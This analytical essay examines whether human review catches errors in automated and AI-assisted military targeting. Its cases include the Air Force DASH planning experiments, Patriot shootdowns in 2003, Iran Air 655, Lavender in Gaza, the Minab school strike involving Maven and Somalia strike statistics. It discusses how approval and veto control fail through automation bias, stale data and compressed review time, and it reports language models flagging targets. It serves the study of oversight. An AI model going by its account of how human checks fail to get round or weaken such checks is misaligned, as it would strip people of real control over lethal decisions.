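Human review could make the results worse. Suppose a crew reviews 1,000 plans from the tool that is right 97% of the time. The crew catches 24 of the 30 invalid plans but also rejects 97 valid ones, or one in ten, so it has 121 plans to replace. If the crew writes the replacements itself and only 48% are valid, 63 of them will be invalid. With the six it missed, that makes 69 invalid plans, more than twice the 30 there would have been without review.

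If the crew instead takes another plan from the software each time, and that plan is also right 97% of the time, only about ten of the 1,000 are invalid. This is a good argument for giving people several options and the power to refuse, but it depends on the second plan not sharing the first one's fault. Software that ignores clouds, for example, may put infrared weapons in both plans.

The calculation is weak support for letting software choose targets. An invalid plan in DASH might have serious consequences, such as a wasted missile or a lost aircraft, but people who know their area may be far better at recognising a civilian than at planning an unfamiliar mission in an hour.

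### Language models as staff planners

Language models can write out a plan and give reasons for it. DASH offers only limited evidence of how well they do this, because the published scores don't separate tools that used language models from those that didn't. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the Air Force's goal as the equivalent of a staff officer who drafts plans and recommendations, while a human commander still gives the orders.

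Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley adds that the developers had designed their tools to limit hallucinations, and defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition Ohlund's claim can't be right, since even the best tool produced some invalid plans. Ohlund presumably meant that the software did not invent facts, such as a false range for a missile. The companies could reduce that risk by tying the software to the data in the briefing package, but a plan that uses only true facts can still leave out a crucial one.

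The label has also caused confusion in the other direction. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the bad options in DASH 2 as sometimes nonsensical, but Claude's example was an oversight that a tired human planner could have made. A reviewer needs different skills to catch each kind of error, since checking a database easily exposes an invented missile, but the reviewer has to think of a missing consideration.

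Senior Airman Besner Carranza and his colleagues in DASH 2 often received reasons with the ranking, which gave battle managers more confidence. That doesn't show whether the reasons improved anyone's judgement, a question the Israeli experiment also left open about added detail. The question is becoming more pressing. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reports on a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and on continuing concerns about how to govern them.

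### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about staffing concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System in exercises before the recent war with Iran. Maven uses computer vision and other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, write that the corps needed only twenty people to perform about as well as the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 American-led invasion of Iraq. That cell handled targets that might soon move or disappear, and it relied on more than 2,000 support staff.

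The comparison is between the staff sizes of two operations with roughly similar output. Kahn and colleagues also write that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This may restate the staffing claim, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100. If 20 people produce what 2,000 used to, the staff time per target falls by a factor of 100, but an individual target may take as long as before.

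It is also unclear whether the two headcounts include the same jobs. The 2003 figure includes support staff. If the twenty are only the people at the screens, a fair count would add the analysts who supply the intelligence and the engineers who maintain the software. The 2003 cell was also fighting a war, with an enemy who hid and civilians nearby, while the organisers of an exercise control how hard the targets are to find.

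Even if the counts match, the comparison shows how much labour the software saved but gives little information about errors. Some of the 2,000 presumably noticed other people's mistakes, whether or not that was their job. If one in a hundred did nothing but check, the old cell had 20 checkers, as many people as the entire new cell. A smaller cell may make fewer mistakes because fewer people handle the information, or it may let more mistakes through. To find out, the corps would have to give both kinds of cell the same targets, including some they should refuse.

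### When the buyer runs the test

The Air Force organised DASH, scored the results and published them through the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing, whose training squadron hosted the events. It also wants the software, but that does not make the figures false. An exercise run this way can show that a program works with real crews and saves time, and that operators are willing to use it. The service also has reason to look for faults, since its crews may one day depend on these tools. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, the squadron's commander, says one aim is to learn exactly what the Air Force should ask companies to build.

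Claude and Ohlund volunteered most of the details that weaken the headline results, including the clouds, the unfamiliar problems and the company that prepared its data. These admissions deserve more weight than the praise because they go against the speakers' interest.

Outsiders still have little information with which to check the results. The public accounts do not name the companies or explain how scorers decided whether a plan was valid. Developers often sat beside the battle managers and improved the software between runs. This is a good way to build a tool, but it makes the final run a poor guide to how the software will perform with a crew that has not worked with its developers.

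The squadron could test how well battle managers catch bad recommendations with little change to its exercises. In one simulated battle in DASH 2's format, it could put an infrared weapon at the top of the list for a target under cloud, then record whether the battle manager chose it. The unclassified events are the best place to do this publicly, because the Air Force intends to move successful tools to classified networks, where any record of missed errors would probably be secret.

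## Accident inquiries in air defence

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. Its accident inquiries cover mistakes by trained crews in a real war, which the experiments and exercises could not. The most useful cases come from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 within two weeks, killing three airmen.

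In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if the operator approves (level 5 on Sheridan's scale), while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator vetoes (level 6). In either mode the operator can abort a missile in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a largely personal account by an Army psychologist with over 35 years' experience of the system. It traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where its software has many more chances to confuse one object with another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but they began using it in combat in 1991 because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step.

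### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

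The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. It traces the wrong symbol to software rules that covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the Patriot crew faced a threat only from Iraq's. The Tornado's descent fit those rules. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

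Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon decided when to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence systems, warns that the word has both senses in this field.

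The crew had a minute to decide, but little information with which to check the system's classification. The symbol was the software's own conclusion, the aircraft did not answer, and they had no wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile. The Army had also trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

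### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command post, which also recorded the jet as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. Because the reports matched, both batteries and the command post became increasingly confident that the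 jet was a missile.

Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, draws on unnamed Army sources to describe the second battery's screen in the investigation *Blue On Blue*. The screen showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery, and indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The crew could have pressed one tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check.

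The accounts differ on the order that led to the launch. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, said "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The Post reports instead that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources support Hawley, as they also describe an order to bring the launchers up that set off an automated launch, but Riggs and Hawley could have relied on some of the same people. Central Command's version may describe the effect of the order rather than its wording.

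They also differ on what the battery fired at. Central Command said that the operators mistook a jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference between radars had created a track where there was no missile. The interceptor then searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. If he is right, the agreement between the batteries and the command post was very little evidence of a real missile, because they all relied on the same faulty radar data. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible.

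### Were the crews in the loop?

Missy Cummings, who ran the Tomahawk experiments, rates the Patriot at level 6 and says its operators have ten seconds to veto an engagement. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that in both shootdowns people were "in the loop" and made the final decision on firing. They cite a paper by Hawley that says the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode.

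Neither the Ministry of Defence nor Hawley states which mode the Patriot was in when it shot down the Tornado. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, and that the Tornado would probably have survived if they had delayed. That fits a mode in which the crew had to approve the launch better than one in which they could only veto it, since their delay would have held up the launch. However, Hawley blames both accidents on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, calls the Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic".

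The two sets of evidence are compatible if the automatic setting applied only to some targets. Hawley and colleagues write that Patriots engaged ballistic missiles in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode", and the system engaged the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The likeliest reading is therefore that the operators approved the launch against the Tornado but could only veto the one against the F/A-18. Their approval of the Tornado launch is an inference.

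Even the F/A-18 case does not fit level 6 neatly. With the launchers on standby, nothing could fire until a person acted, which resembles approval. But the tactical director only approved making the launchers ready, and he did not realise that this would also start an attack. Once they were ready, the crew had seconds at most to veto it. Horowitz and colleagues are right that a human action came before each launch, but in the F/A-18 case no one at the command post had decided to fire, if Hawley's account is correct. Cummings's classification suits the automatic mode, though her ten seconds are far shorter than the minute available in the Tornado case. A single level cannot describe a weapon whose form of control changes with a switch, and perhaps with the type of target.

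The mode probably made little difference in the Tornado case. The crew looked at the track and believed the symbol, so they were unlikely to have used a veto. The mode may well have made a difference in White's case. In semi-automatic mode, the ready launchers would have waited for authorisation, and someone might have used those seconds to check the speed. But the staff of two batteries and a command post were already convinced that a missile was coming, and they might have authorised the launch anyway.

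### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides the ship's missiles. The system's data were correct, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but the crew had to identify the aircraft from those facts. Some of them reported that it was descending. Much of the crew seems to have misread or misremembered the data rather than knowingly rejected it, and the captain acted on what they told him. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias, but their account is slightly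 oversimplified. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

The case is still a strong warning against treating human judgement as the safe fallback. The captain had to authorise the launch, so this was control by approval. The inquiry thought he might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. More trust in the system would probably have saved Flight 655, but the crew that shot down the Tornado should have trusted theirs less. Advice to be sceptical of the software would therefore have been right in only one of the two cases. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether the software was right, such as a display that made an aircraft's speed or change of altitude obvious.

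### How the Army and the Navy prepared their crews

Hawley's main complaint about the Patriot's automatic mode is that it was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement once it had begun. Aegis gives officers finer control. They load rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that determine how the system treats particular kinds of track, and they can automate some kinds while keeping others under manual control. This lets a captain reserve automatic fire for threats that leave no time for manual control. It also requires the crew to know exactly which rules are active, which is harder than monitoring the single switch that the Patriot's tactical director lost track of.

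Training probably mattered at least as much. Hawley writes that after the 1991 war the Army cut Patriot crews' training and experience because it believed the automation worked. The Army's own inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Operators could master every drill without ever having to decide that the system was wrong. The Vincennes crew had a different weakness. They could operate Aegis, but under stress they interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The Navy responded with a long research programme on how teams make decisions under stress.

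A recent accident suggests that the Navy has not solved the problem of misidentified aircraft. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. It hit the first, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the second. Drawing on the Navy's investigation, Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been faulty for weeks and that a data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Someone had tagged both jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

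The investigators also blamed rushed training. During the deployment, the Gettysburg had spent nearly 60% of its time at sea away from the carrier, and an official in the group wanted joint practice lasting longer than two days. The watch officer who could have ordered a halt did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Seck doesn't say which firing mode the ship was in, so the accident cannot be used as evidence for or against approval. It does show that a crew can be wrong about whether its means of checking are working, which would lower d in the earlier calculation without anyone noticing.

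### Punishment and reform

| Shootdown | What misled the crew | Control at launch | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Their own false reports, against correct data | Approval | None |
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | Probably approval | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile track shared by several units | Automatic, after an order to ready the launchers | A board recommended a reprimand; Central Command announced no discipline |
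| F/A-18, 2024 | Faulty IFF and a wrong tag | Unclear | Captain relieved; other measures not public |

In the Tornado case, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command had found no negligence and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

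In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says that an Army board recommended a general officer's reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. The Post quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both statements can be true, since Central Command's chief asked for a review of the findings before their release and may have dropped the reprimand. The Army can also treat a reprimand as an administrative measure rather than a punishment. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved. He accuses the board of hindsight bias, saying it judged the officer by evidence whose meaning was clear only after the aircraft came down.

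Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced in August 1988 that nobody would be punished for Flight 655. The only officer known to have lost a post was the captain of the Gettysburg, after an accident that killed no one. Whether individuals had followed or contradicted the machine therefore had little effect on what happened to them.

The Patriot inquiries mostly recommended changes to equipment and procedures. The British inquiry called for research into how the Tornado's IFF fails, a cockpit warning for every type of failure, and an IFF check after each take-off. The Defense Science Board panel recommended repairing the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The panel was puzzled that these poor results had never led to a lasting fix. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between air defence units, and more operator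 control over the Patriot's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

The quickest change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. Hawley doubts that the rule could have worked against a ballistic missile, because a request to the Air Force would often take too long. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

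The Army also added oversight to launch decisions and taught trainees to question how the system had classified a track. But it did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army in 1992 about its reliance on automation, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the two official inquiries support much of his diagnosis.

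### The errors that supervisors stopped

Inquiries follow accidents, so they seldom examine cases in which a supervisor prevented one. A few such cases are on record from 2003. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly brought down an F/A-18. On the night White died, the system at a battery about 100 miles to the south began displaying the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and the jet survived. The next day, the system at the battery that had killed White showed fifteen missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back.

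The southern battery allows the closest comparison between crews with less and more time, because it was farther from the supposed threat and its officers had longer to look. The comparison fits the idea that more time helps people catch errors, but it is only one pair of cases, and both accounts come from unnamed sources. The third case is weaker evidence of ordinary vigilance, since fifteen simultaneous missiles were hard to believe and the officers had learned from a death the day before.

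Nobody has published the number of errors that crews had a chance to catch. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first thirty days, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose the software had classified 99.95% of those sorties correctly and mistaken the rest, one in 2,000, for missiles. It would have raised about 20 false alarms, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Even a system with such a low error rate can be dangerous to trust when enemy missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights.

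Riggs writes that the real number of false missile tracks ran into the hundreds. If there were 200, 1% of them ended with a Patriot hitting an aircraft. The crews can't be credited with stopping all of the other 99%, because some of those tracks may have vanished after a second, pointed at empty desert, or appeared while the launchers were on standby. As a share of launches, the figure is much higher. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Neither percentage measures how often a supervisor who saw a false track rejected it.

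The benefits of automatic fire are just as hard to measure. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable one, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It also noted that the Patriot's automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, which never came. With nine missiles spread over a month, crews who had to approve each engagement might have stopped nearly all of them, or might have let one through while checking whether it was a jet.

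## Evidence from wartime targeting in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Military investigators could question the Patriot crews, and they published at least part of what they found. Outsiders know much less about the bombing campaigns in which armies have used AI. Their sources are death counts, brief official statements, and accounts from many anonymous officers and officials. These sources show a good deal about the pace of attacks, the number of reviewers and the risks that commanders accepted, but they seldom show what a program recommended in a particular strike or what the person who approved the strike looked at. They also contain almost no evidence about veto control, because nearly all of them describe people approving attacks.

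### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army acknowledges using Gospel, a program that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The army said on its website in November 2023 that the program's output is a recommendation that should match an analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until early 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, compared with about 50 a year in the past. He said the army attacked half of them. Analysts may have rejected the other half, or the army may have lacked the time or a reason to attack them.

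Lavender rates people instead of buildings. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members. About two weeks into the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the program was right about 90% of the time. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

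If that is accurate, officers reviewed every recommendation but could catch almost none of the errors. In the earlier calculation, r would be 1 and d close to zero. Checking the target's sex can catch a woman the program marked by mistake, but not a civil defence worker whose phone habits resemble a fighter's or a man who has inherited a fighter's phone. Abraham's sources mention the last two as typical errors. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it.

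A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain the 20-second reviews very well. Spending three minutes on each of the 37,000 people would have taken 1,850 hours, which 100 officers could have done in less than three days. The extra time would have helped only if the officers had also been given information besides the rating.

The officers said they copied hundreds of names at a time from the program's lists into tracking software, which sent an alert when a marked man entered his home. A person then ordered the bombing of that house. This was still control by approval, but officers chose the targets in batches, often well before the strike. Some officers said the army had bombed houses after the target had left, an error that checking the original list more carefully would not have prevented.

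The Israeli army rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own rules. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since both sides could be describing a database that produces a score. Without the army's records, outsiders can't determine whether analysts made these checks. The Guardian's article adds little independent evidence, because it draws on the same six accounts, which +972 shared with it before publication.

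The thresholds that commanders accepted may have mattered more than the 20-second reviews that most readers remembered. Abraham's sources said that the number of marked people kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold for a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, so the list grows and probably becomes less accurate. Suppose a threshold of 90 yields 10,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and lowering it to 70 adds another 20,000, 15% of them wrong. The list would triple, while the number of wrong names would rise sevenfold, from 500 to 3,500. An officer who later spent an hour checking one name would not correct the errors among the others.

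Later reporting focused more on commanders' choices. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times, drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that on the first day of the war the army's leaders let mid-ranking officers order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians each, on a much wider range of targets than before. The army also used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find new ones. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. Under such rules, a reviewer with no automation bias could approve a strike that killed 20 civilians and still meet the army's standards.

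The Israeli experiment described earlier doesn't refute the officers, since its participants had no commander telling them to adopt the list.

The Israeli army has occasionally punished officers for a wrong strike. In April 2024, after its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. It said people had misidentified the target and breached procedure. It is not publicly known to have disciplined anyone over a strike that began with a Lavender rating. Blame for such a strike would also be harder to assign to one person, because the error could come from the program, the cut-off score, the sample check or the officer who had 20 seconds to review the target.

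### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use computer vision to find people and vehicles in drone footage. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence and helps staff turn them into a list of targets. It was the main American targeting software when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

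Most of the detail here also comes from unnamed officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review. In past wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each would serve the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a May 2026 CNN report by Lyngaas, cites multiple sources who said that AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude had sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. By then, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on such uses.

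The Pentagon's public demonstration fits this account. In a Palantir video from March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how Maven identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. He said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Each of those transfers also gave a person a chance to notice something odd about the target.

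American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had prepared the opening list beforehand, so this figure doesn't show how fast people reviewed the targets. A claim by Gen. Michael Kurilla, former head of US Central Command, is more worrying for human review. He said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with room for more. In military usage, dynamic targets are those identified during an operation rather than in advance. If Kurilla meant the word in that sense, people would have to find, check and approve more than a thousand new targets in a single day. However, he was describing what the system could do, and didn't say how often it had done so.

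Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. A Pentagon official added that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for any AI tool. Nothing in the published accounts contradicts Hegseth's claim if "decision" means the final order. The accounts describe control by approval, with several stages of human review, and none mentions a strike that went ahead because nobody stopped it. It isn't clear whether commanders approved the first day's targets one by one or as a list. Either method counts as a human in the loop under the definitions at the start, as long as the list names particular objects.

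### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died, and Reuters could not confirm the early Iranian count. By any of these figures, it is the deadliest known case in which AI-assisted software listed the wrong target.

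The building stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026.

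#### Did a machine nominate the school?

Published accounts seem to conflict on whether AI contributed to the targeting of the school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It also cites officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called human error in wartime. In May, Lyngaas wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any role.

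Officials who later spoke about the Pentagon's investigation described a sequence that fits both of the March accounts. They said the site went into Maven with its outdated label, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day. People had misclassified the building years earlier, and Maven turned that old database error into an attack option by recommending a strike. It isn't publicly known whether Claude had any part in the recommendation.

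This account comes from unnamed people directly involved in the investigation, so it is better evidence than outside speculation, but it is not a published finding. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* lists the same causes but credits them to a Bloomberg News investigation, which also appears to be the source of the Los Angeles Times article. The two newspapers should probably count as one source.

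#### Why nobody caught it

The officials say that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. These staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as evidence that the file was sound, when the software may never have been checking for such problems. The students who missed events on their gauges, by contrast, had an aid that was supposed to announce them.

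Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir has an obvious interest in denying responsibility. But if its account is right, a clear on-screen list of what the software does not check might have helped more than a better algorithm.

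After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for facts that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work said it has caught some anomalies. It could have caught the problem with this target only with access to the 2019 remarks or recent images of the site. The function also makes the staff's old assumption partly true, which gives them more reason to stop checking targets themselves. The Pentagon would need to know what share of outdated files the function misses before it could tell whether the addition makes such strikes less likely.

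Central Command's civilian harm team did not review the Minab site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. Staff would map the civilian surroundings, estimate who was likely to be present and look for less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, cutting several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

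If a basic check takes 15 minutes, checking a thousand targets takes 250 hours. Ten people could finish in just over three working days, but one person would need more than six weeks. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A reviewer who looked only at the file in Maven would have seen the same wrong label, while one who opened a satellite image might have seen the soccer pitch.

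The officials say the US administration's order for an overwhelming first blow compressed the time for finalising targets. The air-defence argument for fast decisions does not apply, because planners were not responding to an incoming missile. They could have left the school site off the first day's list and checked it on the second day, though this would have given the Revolutionary Guard's navy a little more time.

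The Minab strike also shows that an average error rate is a poor measure of harm. If the school had been the only wrong target among the first thousand, the list would have been 99.9% accurate. By 10 March the Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted 194 children among the war's dead. At least 123 children died at Minab, so if the two counts are comparable, a single error accounted for more than 60% of those deaths.

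#### The investigation by December 2026

Within days of the strike, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* describes the formal inquiry that followed in March, under a general from outside Central Command. Officials now say some Pentagon staff knew within hours.

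In June, according to the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026), senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel money until he submitted the findings. In July, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had postponed a related review of the intelligence. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some staff that the report would not be published until after the November elections at the earliest. No release had been reported by December.

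Congress may not be able to force the Pentagon to release the report. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. While the Pentagon still calls the investigation "ongoing", it could comply without handing over anything. The provision also would not require publication.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran went further than the Pentagon. It reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but it has no power to punish anyone. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and President Trump had said in July that he doubted anyone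 would ever be able to say what happened.

That month, witnesses at a hearing in Washington concluded that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Minab case supports them only in showing that a chain of people can approve a terrible error. It provides no evidence that a veto would have worked better, because the people who would have held it were looking at the same label.

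### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, but the conflict monitor Airwars, which also helped make the feature about Christo, has looked for a pattern across many strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American attacks in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced Maven at an airbase there, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Intercept, an American news site, co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

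Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Its researchers counted the strikes, and the minimum number of civilians reported killed, in the two years before and the two years after the date. The table uses the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article. The figures in the third row were calculated by division.

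| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

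The rise in risk per strike is also uncertain because it rests on small numbers, about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had stayed the same and strikes were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four. The sharp rise in the number of strikes cannot be dismissed as chance.

Maven may have contributed to that rise, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the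 number of strikes and the risk to civilians in each, even without Maven.

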